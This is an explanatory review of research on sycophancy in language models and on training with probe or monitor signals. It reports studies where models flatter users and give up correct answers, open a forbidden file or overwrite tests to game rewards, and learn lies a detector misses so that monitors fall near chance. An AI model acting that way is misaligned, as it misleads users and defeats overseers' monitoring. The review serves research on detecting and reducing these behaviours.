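On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback.

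The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) cites research from before the update that found that training on human preferences makes models more likely to reverse their position and validate users without good reason.

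Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The user trial was unlikely to detect it either, because it measured approval, and people often approve of a model that agrees with them.

This case doesn't show that OpenAI needed to look inside the model. Testing the model on the same questions with and without a user's opinion might have exposed factual sycophancy without access to activations. This comparison would have been less useful for detecting flattery and misplaced reassurance, which have no correct answer to check against. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems.

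### Where the user's opinion takes effect

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models, most with about seven billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test. When they added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option, the models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions that a model could not have answered correctly anyway, and random guessing among four options would match the user's choice 25% of the time.

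To see where the opinion took effect, the team used the logit lens. It takes the step that normally turns the final activation into word scores and applies it to earlier layers, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. For each option x, the team computed

decision score(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

where l_x is the option's logit, and l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest logits among the four options. If options A to D have logits of 2, 5, 1 and 3, A scores (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25 and B scores 1.

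In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's wrong one scored clearly higher in the first ten layers. The scores diverged at around layers 16 to 19, where the right answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion and the user's answer pulled ahead if it did. The right answer never gained a strong lead when the prompt contained an opinion, so the opinion seems to stop the model from settling on the right answer, rather than overriding a choice the model has already made.

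The team also tried activation patching. Inserting the layer-32 activation from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. The reverse swap raised it to 47%. But layer 32 is the last layer, and the only step left is to turn its activation into word scores. Swapping that activation is nearly the same as swapping the answers, so the result is little evidence of where the opinion takes effect. The logit lens locates the change better, although it is only correlational.

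The models gave in 13.6% more often on average when the opinion was in the first person ("I believe") than when the prompt attributed it to someone else ("they believe"). Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor had less effect, changing any model's rate by at most 4.4%.

### Attention heads that respond to doubt

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when challenged. They asked two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. After each answer, the user expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure.

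Gemma kept a right answer on 31% of the questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 21%. It also corrected a wrong answer on 11%, so giving way to a challenge is sometimes an improvement. The team measured

sycophancy rate = answers changed from right to wrong / first answers that were right

which for Gemma is about 21/52, or 40%.

A linear probe on Gemma's residual stream distinguished sycophantic second answers from steadfast ones with up to 99.6% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from wording. In the paper's example, only the sycophantic answer opens with an apology, and a probe could learn to detect apologies.

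The team also trained a separate probe on each attention head. Only the probes on a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, were highly accurate. While the model wrote its second answer, these heads attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's apology, whereas other heads spread their attention over the whole conversation.

### Whether one direction covers every kind

If all kinds of sycophancy share a direction in a model's internal representations, a company can monitor or suppress them together. Baez and colleagues tested whether they do by training probes on either factual or opinion sycophancy and testing each probe on both. All the examples were conversations in which the user pushed back, and GPT-5 labelled the model's replies. A person checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 88.

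| AUROC | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on factual, tested on opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Trained and tested on opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trained on opinion, tested on factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The difference-of-means directions followed the same pattern. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. A company therefore can't assume that a result from one model applies to another. For detection, a simple remedy is to train probes on a mixture of the two kinds. These probes reached at least 0.92 on both kinds in both models.

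Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise in Qwen3-30B, using sums and simple facts. In the early layers, sycophantic and genuine agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

The later layers therefore represent repeating a user's mistake differently from confirming a true statement, even though the model agrees with the user in both cases. This difference may not be specific to sycophancy. Every sycophantic agreement in this design contains a false statement and every genuine one a true statement, so a general representation of truth could account for part of the separation. However, Genadi and colleagues found that their sycophancy direction differed from an earlier "truthful" direction.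 Steering with the truthful direction made Gemma's answers more accurate but barely changed how often it abandoned a correct answer.

### Subtracting a direction

To reduce sycophancy by steering, the software computes

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction and α sets the strength. Suppose the average activation is (4, 1) when a model agrees with its user and (2, 1) when it disagrees. The difference-of-means direction v is then (2, 0). With α = 1, an activation of (4, 3) becomes (2, 3), whose first number matches the disagreement average. With α = 0.5, it moves halfway, to (3, 3).

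Genadi and colleagues steered with probe weights instead of a difference of means, and compared several places to apply them. They prompted the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly. They used random directions as a control, because any disturbance might change some answers.

| Method | Gemma: right answers given up | Llama: right answers given up | Gemma: second answers right | Llama: second answers right |
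|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7% | 51.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Prompt | 40.7% | 37.5% | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% | 46.9% | 39.0% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% | 53.6% | 49.3% |

Steering the attention heads worked best and left the accuracy of first answers almost unchanged. Steering the residual stream had little effect, even though the near-perfect probe was trained there. This is another case where information that could be read from a model's activations gave little control over its behavior.

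On Llama, the random direction alone reduced the rate to 42.7%, so much of the improvement may be unrelated to sycophancy. The prompt also raised the accuracy of Llama's second answers almost as much as steering did, and it raised the accuracy of first answers from 51.8% to 58.5%.

Gemma's second answers improved by 11 points. Judging by the rates in the table, only about 5 of those points came from keeping more right answers, and the rest came from correcting more wrong ones. Llama's whole gain came from keeping more right answers.

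The steered models sometimes still apologised. In one example, Gemma told the user they were "absolutely correct to question me" and then repeated its original, correct answer. This fits the finding that agreement and flattery have different directions. Apologies may still help researchers find a direction for giving in. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which is mainly about training, the most effective of three steering directions came from replies that explicitly stated agreement or disagreement.

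On other tests, steering helped Llama much less, and its effect on Gemma varied. On MMLU, it reduced the rate from 52.0% to 44.4% for Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% for Llama, though the prompt worked slightly better than steering for Llama. On ARC, a set of science questions, Llama's rate fell by about 7 points and Gemma's by less than one.

Steering in the wrong place can also make the answers worse. Steering four of Llama's MLP layers at once reduced the accuracy of its first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%. Steering several layers frequently made the text incoherent or repetitive.

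Where factual and opinion sycophancy have different directions, steering with both may help. Baez and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with a single direction from mixed examples, and then with two directions whose strengths they set separately. The lowest rate of factual sycophancy was 11% with one direction and 9% with two, and the lowest rate of opinion sycophancy was 14% with one and 7% with two. They excluded settings where too many replies neither gave in nor held firm. Using two strengths gives many more settings to try, so the search with two directions was more likely to find a low rate by chance.

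### Persona vectors and graded features

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the search for such directions. Their persona vectors are difference-of-means directions for character traits, including sycophancy. A company can monitor a trait by measuring how far an activation points along its vector, or change the model's behaviour by steering with the vector.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that a single vector mixes several concepts and poorly measures how sycophantic an answer is. They instead use a sparse autoencoder and examples with different degrees of sycophancy. A model writes a neutral reply, then rewrites it three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so, giving seven levels from −3 to +3.

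The team keeps a feature only if its average activity never falls on the way from level 0 to level +3, or from 0 to −3. A feature with averages of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 passes, while one with 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 1.5 does not. To reduce sycophancy, the software sets the features from the sycophantic side to zero and computes

x′ = Dec(f′) + (x − Dec(f))

where x is the activation, f and f′ are the lists of feature activities before and after the change, and Dec turns a list back into an activation. The term in brackets restores whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the edit changes only the chosen features. The method increased the cost of running Llama 3.1 8B by about 10%.

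The team tested steering on 50 scenarios in which users described themselves and then asked a question. A language-model judge checked each response for three signs of sycophancy: emotional validation, indirectness and accepting the user's framing. The score is the share of these signs present, so lower is better. Graded features and the better of two anti-sycophancy prompts both scored 0.33, while persona vectors scored 0.43.

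The 0.33 came from the best of ten versions of the method. The worst scored 0.48, and results varied a lot between scenarios. The advantage over persona vectors is therefore only suggestive, and the method had no advantage over a prompt. The score also doesn't measure whether answers are correct.

The method is probably a much weaker detector than its accuracy suggests. Its best classifier sorted replies into levels −3, 0 and +3 with 98.3% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, reached at most 63.9%. But the "correct" label was the level that the prompt had asked for. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the supposedly neutral replies on a scale from −10 to +10, it gave them an average of 6.04, well towards the sycophantic end, so a judge that correctly called such a reply sycophantic would be marked wrong.

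Some of the chosen features also had unhelpful labels. The automatic label for one was "List structure markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities", which would mean little to anyone trying to understand why the system had flagged an answer.

### Asking about both sides

Most tests of steering count how often a model agrees with users who are wrong, so a model that disagreed with everyone would get a perfect score. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) checks for such indiscriminate disagreement by presenting both sides of each topic in separate conversations. For example, one user says the Earth is flat and another says it is round, and the test records how often the model agrees with each.

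Buchan tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 25 topics, telling it to act as a friend having a casual chat. The model agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, which shows that it was following the user. It also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually rejected the opposite claim, which suggests a stable preference. Asking about only one side would not have distinguished such a preference from deference.

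Buchan scored each topic by the lower of its two agreement rates. If a model agrees with one side 95% of the time and the other 85%, the topic scores 85%. If the rates are 95% and 5%, it scores 5%.

He then computed a direction from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing activations at layer 8, and steered the model towards disagreement. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%, from an average of 93%. On settled facts, agreement with the true statement also fell, by 14% in one analysis and 20% in another. The steered model was less likely to affirm that the Earth is round, that the Moon landing happened and that vaccines do not cause autism.

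A test that used only the false versions of these facts would have missed this. The model almost never agreed with them even before steering, so its agreement could hardly fall, and steering would have seemed harmless.

The numerical example above shows how the problem can arise. Suppose the activation is (4, 3) when the model agrees with a false claim and (4, −1) when it agrees with a true one. Their average is (4, 1), the same agreeing average as before. If the activations for disagreeing with a false claim and a true one are (2, 3) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 1). The second number distinguishes true claims from false ones, but it cancels out of v, which is still (2, 0). Subtracting v therefore pushes agreement with true claims towards disagreement by the same amount as agreement with false ones.

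In the real activations, Buchan similarly found that sycophantic and factual agreement lay in clearly different subspaces, yet the steering direction overlapped with both about equally. He describes the distinction as readable but not "writable" by this method. The geometry doesn't explain why sycophantic agreement fell so much further than factual agreement. A random direction produced a difference of only 7 percentage points between the two groups, compared with 75 for the steering direction, so the pattern isn't a general effect of disturbing the model. Buchan suggests that factual agreement may recover better as the model continues writing, but he did not test this.

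The lower of a topic's two agreement rates predicted how much steering would change it, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because steering can't lower agreement with one side much if the model already rarely agrees with it.

Changing the prompt worked better than steering. Removing the instruction to act as a friend cut agreement on the sycophantic topics from 93% to 5%, and the model still affirmed the true facts every time. Adding steering at half the earlier strength to this neutral prompt reduced agreement with true facts from 100% to 70%. A company that tuned the steering in friendly conversations, where the same strength reduced that agreement by only 3%, would underestimate the damage elsewhere.

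Buchan's results come from one compressed 8-billion-parameter model, and the same kind of steering barely worked on Mistral-7B. They also conflict with those of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who increased sycophantic agreement with little effect on genuine agreement. Buchan built a direction by contrasting all agreement with all disagreement, while Vennemeyer and colleagues built separate directions for agreement with true and false claims. Their steering also took effect only from about layer 20 of Qwen3-30B, after the two directions had diverged. Buchan used layer 8 of Llama, which may come before any such split.

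This suggests that a more specific direction is possible, but Vennemeyer and colleagues haven't shown that it can remove sycophancy. Their models almost never agreed with false claims on these easy questions, so they had to induce sycophancy instead. A dual-stance test of their direction on a model that is already sycophantic would be more informative.

### A less sycophantic model can be a more stubborn one

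Overcorrecting for sycophancy can mean rejecting a true statement or ignoring good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that factual sycophancy is mostly a general tendency to revise answers based on the prompt, with too much weight on what the user says.

They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. All four followed a wrong answer endorsed in the prompt more often when the endorsement came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as having a better track record. Wang and colleagues had found that small models ignored claims of expertise, but those models were much older, and the claims were ones users made about themselves.

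The team also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. Some prompts said the user would see the answer, and others said only an independent grader would. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against deliberate flattery in the moment, although training on users' approval could still have created the habit.

If sycophancy and useful updating are so closely related, reducing one may reduce the other. In a further test, half the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and the prompt now suggested the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was less sycophantic by this measure, but its gap between source and user was also smaller, at 6 points compared with 20, so a low sycophancy score doesn't show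 that a model weighs evidence well.

Anti-sycophancy prompts had the same side effect, even though they mentioned only users. Steering two open models also produced it. The more an intervention reduced deference to users, the more it reduced uptake of information from credible sources, with correlations of 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones. The prompt that worked so well in Buchan's experiment might therefore have this side effect too, but his test could not detect it because it contains no new evidence.

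Shapira and colleagues also zeroed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. Sycophancy fell and performance on standard benchmarks stayed largely intact, but the models accepted corrections from reliable sources less often. A developer relying on those benchmarks would miss this loss. A developer who edits a model to reduce sycophancy also needs to ask it questions it first gets wrong, supply a reliable correction, and count how often it changes its answer.

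## Training a model on signals from its own internals

Steering has to alter a model's activations every time the model runs. A developer with a probe for some fault could instead train the fault away, using the probe as part of the training signal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write the adjusted reward as

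r′ = r − λs

where r is the ordinary reward for the task, s is the probe's score for the unwanted property, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a flattering answer earns a task reward of 0.9 and a sycophancy score of 0.8, while an accurate answer earns 0.7 and 0.1. Without a penalty, training favours the flattering answer. With λ = 0.5, the adjusted rewards are 0.5 and 0.65, so training favours the accurate one. But an equally flattering answer with the same task reward and a sycophancy score of only 0.1 would earn 0.85, the highest of the three. Training may therefore stop the flattery or only stop the probe from detecting it. Determined adversaries and optimisation pressure can defeat activation-based detectors, so a low probe score after training is weak evidence that the model has stopped flattering.

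In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) penalised signs of sycophancy that a probe found inside a reward model, which made several open models less sycophantic. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used internal features as the reward itself to train a model to correct its low-confidence claims.

Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique" because it could ruin the tools that auditors depend on. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has argued that researching the technique is reasonable.

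### When a lie detector taught honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, looked for the conditions that lead to honesty or to evasion. They built 65,000 examples, each with a prompt that lists some facts, a user's question about one of them, a truthful reply, and a deceptive reply. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

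The detector was a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Cundy and Gleave did not use it as a direct penalty. It only helped simulated labellers, who preferred lies they hadn't noticed, to choose between the two replies. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share p of lies, the average value of a lie is

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

which is more than 1 only when p is below a third. A model that could not predict which lies the detector would miss should therefore become honest even with a fairly poor detector.

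That did not happen with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to each prompt. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the trained models lied more than 85% of the time. The gap between 33% and 70% suggests that the models learned which lies the detector would miss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, led to much less lying. The table shows three of the trained models.

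| Training method | Lies caught during labelling | Lies in the trained model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO gives the model feedback on its own attempts, so it can discover what earns a high reward, while DPO offers only one pair of replies per question. The third condition was the strength of a penalty, called KL regularisation, for moving away from the original model's outputs. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of replies were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90%, the penalty's strength mattered much less.

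They recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, strong regularisation towards an honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used in training. The first recommendation is hard to meet. Their detector worked on the same kind of examples it was trained on, whereas the probes that the UK AI Security Institute tested on trained lies caught far fewer. Their starting model had also been trained to be honest beforehand, which made regularisation towards it more useful.

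### Penalising what a model relies on

A model may need to represent a concept that should not affect its decisions. For example, a résumé screener can represent an applicant's gender without using it, and a model can represent its user's opinion without deferring to it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) propose a method for such cases, Reliance Shaping, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They all work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in showing that training on internal signals is safe.

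Reliance Shaping penalises the influence of a concept on the model's decision. In the sycophancy experiments, the decision is the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer in a training pair over the rejected one. Let h be an activation, v the direction for sycophancy, and g the gradient, which shows how fast the margin changes as each number in h changes. The most successful version computes

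ν = (g·v)(h·v)

and adds λν², averaged over the examples, to the training loss. Suppose v is (1, 0), h is (2, 3) and g is (0.5, 1). Then ν = 0.5 × 2 = 1. If training changes g to (0, 1), ν falls to zero although h hasn't changed. The model still represents sycophancy as strongly as before, but the margin no longer depends on it. The penalty would also vanish if h lost its component along v, so a low penalty alone doesn't show which of the two has happened.

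Fel and colleagues tested this on OLMo 3, an open model that becomes more sycophantic during DPO, even though a language-model judge found signs of sycophancy in under 1% of the training data, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. This is probably because a large Qwen model wrote most of the preferred answers and a small one the rejected answers, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic. OLMo may learn this difference from the data as a whole, without any single example showing it.

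Removing suspicious examples therefore achieved little. This filtering, adding a probe penalty to the reward, and prompting for the unwanted behaviour during training all reduced sycophancy only by making the model learn less from DPO, much as a lower learning rate would. With Reliance Shaping, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed about as sycophantic as it had been before DPO and kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

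The test measures how often the model changes its answer to a factual question after being told the answer is wrong. A model that had become less likely to change any answer, even a wrong one, would also do well. Shapira and colleagues found that other ways of reducing sycophancy made models less likely to accept reliable corrections, and this test would not reveal that side effect.

The method depends on the choice of the direction v. In an image experiment, the team trained a classifier on birds whose background always matched their type, then tried to stop it from relying on the background. On the hardest group of images, the classifier was right about 90% of the time when v was a difference-of-means direction and about 80% when v was the weights of a probe trained on the same data. A probe's weights are the ones that best detect a concept, and they may not match the direction in which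 activations change with that concept. In the sycophancy experiments, the evidence that v was right came from steering the model with it. The training passages that most activated v looked no more sycophantic than those that activated a random direction.

### Penalties for reward hacking

For reward hacking, Fel and colleagues used a different method, which they call expression shaping. It applies the penalty r′ = r − λs, with some rescaling. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles in which one file contained the target number and the instructions told the model not to open it. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With the penalty, the model almost never opened the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without it. Discarding the attempts in which the model had opened the file worked in only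 one of three runs.

Without any training on chess, the models then tried chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file. The model given ordinary training opened the file in 99% of cases, while the penalised models did so in at most 0.4%.

This setting was favourable for the penalty because the model had another easy way to earn the full reward once it stopped opening the file. The prompt gave a range for the target, and the target was always the lowest number in that range. In many real tasks, the honest alternative is much harder.

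In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got worse results in a test independent of Goodfire. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests that checked its code. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat when a probe or a language-model judge penalised cheating. Without a monitor, it learned to cheat in every run on the hard problem set and in 60% of runs on an easier set.

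The team also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn, which fits the gap between 33% and 70% in Cundy and Gleave's results. A developer therefore can't choose a monitor for training by its accuracy on a fixed test set.

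Wong and colleagues then tried a sycophancy task. A patient's question suggests a diagnosis, and the model receives the full reward for matching a physician's answer but half the reward for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. Penalising answers flagged by the probe didn't reduce sycophancy. The team then dropped flagged answers from training instead, lowered the probe's threshold and added easier questions. Together these changes brought sycophancy down to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, but performance fell slightly. A stronger language-model judge, also with a lower threshold and easier questions, reduced sycophancy equally well without that drop in performance. On a third task, writing biographies without inventing facts, the improved judge eliminated invented facts, while the probe barely reduced them.

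### Whether the monitors still work

A developer can use a probe's score to train a model in two ways. One is to treat the score as a fixed number, so that training changes only which answers the model is likely to write. The other is to also pass gradients through the probe, adjusting the model's weights so that the same answer gets a lower score. Fel and colleagues compared the two methods, checking both the original probe and a new linear probe trained on the changed model.

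| Fault and method | Measure | Original probe before | Original probe after | New probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Reliance Shaping | AUROC | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.00 |
| Reward hacking, score as a fixed number | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Reward hacking, training through the probe | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, training through the probe | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

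New probes worked well in every row, but a developer who trained through a probe and then kept using it would have a monitor little better than chance. For reward hacking and harmful answers, these checks used a stored set of labelled texts that the trained model had not written. They show that the model still distinguishes good examples from bad ones when it reads them, but they don't show that a probe would catch new misbehaviour the model produces itself. Training a new probe also requires fresh labels, which are easy to get when the behaviour is opening a file but hard to get when it is lying.

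The harmful-answer experiment follows earlier work in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models directly against a probe. When they left the probe unchanged, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. Harmfulness fell substantially when they updated the probe after every step.

The probe penalises bad answers but does not specify what a good answer is. The models from this experiment explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Many of their answers were garbled, and one model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas. Fel and colleagues reduced harmfulness further by scoring answers with an unmodified copy of the original model, but their models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% for the earlier method. These comparisons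 come from single training runs.

Libon and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B against updated deception probes. Its honesty score on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and its answers stayed coherent. The team appears to have used the same 100 prompts to pick the best version of each model and to score it, which would inflate the gain. Still, the result shows that training against a deception probe can change what a model tells users, at least on a test that checks its answers against its stated beliefs.

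The language models trained in these experiments all had 32 billion parameters or fewer. Fel and colleagues say it is still an open question whether monitors would keep working through the much longer training of the largest models.

### Choosing training data with a probe

A milder use of a probe is to select the training data and then train in the usual way. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma 3 1B write five replies to each toxic comment. A probe picked the least toxic reply as the preferred answer and the most toxic as the rejected one, and they trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, or to 11% when a text classifier picked the pairs. With 100 test prompts and one run, the gap between the two methods is three replies. Wehner and Fritz had not expected the probe to beat the classifier,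 because toxicity is visible in the text. They suggest trying the method on deception, which often isn't visible in the text.

Developers can also use a probe to remove examples before training. Bhalla and colleagues, also at Goodfire, planted traits such as overconfidence and formality in 5% of a model's training data, then tried to keep the model from learning them. For broad traits, removing the tokens that expressed them was less reliable than changing the reward or steering the model during training. OLMo's sycophancy is an extreme case, since there was almost nothing to remove.

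Using a probe to select training data puts less pressure on the probe than a direct penalty does, but the model can still learn to evade it. Cundy and Gleave's detector only influenced labels, and some of their models still learned to lie without being detected.

### Keeping one detector out of training

A developer can train with one detector and reserve another to check the result. If the first detector's score improves and the second one's doesn't, the model has probably adapted to the first. Wehner and Fritz reserved two probes trained on separate data. After DPO with a single probe, the reserved probes had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.866 after DPO with the text classifier. In this small test, using a probe to choose the preference pairs did less damage to later monitoring than using text alone.

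The reserved detector has to differ enough from the one used in training to make different mistakes. In the programming experiment, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three other language-model judges that were not used in training. A developer who had reserved one of those three would have had little protection. A probe reserved to check a text judge, or a behavioural test reserved to check a probe, is more likely to fail independently.

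A reserved detector also loses its independence if the developer keeps changing the training until the detector stops raising flags. Fel and colleagues point out that ordinary development already creates this indirect pressure whenever a team adjusts rewards or settings in response to faults its monitors found.
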